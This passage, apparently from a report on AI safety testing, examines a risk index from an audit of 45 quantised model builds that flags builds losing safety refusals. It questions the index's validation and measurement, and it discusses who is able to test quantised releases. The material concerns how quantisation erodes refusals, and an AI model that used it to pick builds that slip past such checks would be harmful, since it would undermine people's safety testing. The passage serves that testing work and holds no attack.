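Each *φ* is the size of one change, scaled so that the smallest in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. Each weight *w* depends on how closely that change tracked the loss of refusals. A build that scores below 0.10 counts as low-risk.

The index marked 23 of the audit's 45 quantised builds as low-risk and flagged the other 22 for further testing. Those 22 included all ten builds that Kadadekar wanted to catch: the nine that had lost refusals while keeping their quality, and one borderline case. Ten builds is a small sample, so even this perfect result is compatible with a true detection rate of 72%.

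A much simpler rule, which requires no measurements, does equally well on the same data. Sending every AWQ, GPTQ, 2-bit and 3-bit build for testing would select 23 of the 45 builds, including all ten dangerous ones. The rule was chosen after seeing the results, but the index's weights and cut-off also come from these 45 builds.

Kadadekar checked the index by leaving out one build at a time, recalculating the weights from the other 44 and scoring the missing build. The index still caught all ten. This is a weak check, because other builds of the same model stayed in the data and the features and cut-off stayed the same. Leaving out a whole model at a time would be a stricter test. Nobody has yet reported a test on new models, and Kadadekar warns that the index needs recalibrating before anyone uses it with other software.

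Part of the index's success may also come from how the audit measured refusals. If a keyword judge produced the refusal rates, as seems likely for the largest losses, more varied openings would lower the measured rate even when the model still refused. The index would then partly predict the judge's mistakes.

In any case, the index saves little work. To calculate it, a tester has to run both builds on a set of harmful prompts and collect the replies, and labelling those replies gives the refusal rate directly.

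### Who is in a position to test

A company that hosts a model, whether its own or somebody else's open model, controls every setting on its servers and can test the exact system it serves. It can repeat the test whenever engineers change the weight format, kernels or template.

Responsibility for testing is harder to assign when a volunteer quantises open weights and thousands of people download the result. The original developer can't test every version others make. The volunteer has both the original and the quantised version, but may have no safety expertise and no budget for judging outputs. An app developer who uses the quantised version knows what the app's users will ask, but may never have run the original.

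A developer could release its own tested 4-bit and 8-bit builds, so that fewer people need to make their own. It could also publish the original model's replies to a standard set of prompts, along with the settings that produced them. Anyone with a quantised copy could then compare its replies with the published ones, prompt by prompt, without running the much larger original, although this would not separate the effects of rounding from those of differences in software. Tutorials such as Arm's already ask readers to compare a quantised build with its original on two benchmarks, and they could add a set of harmful and harmless requests to the same command.
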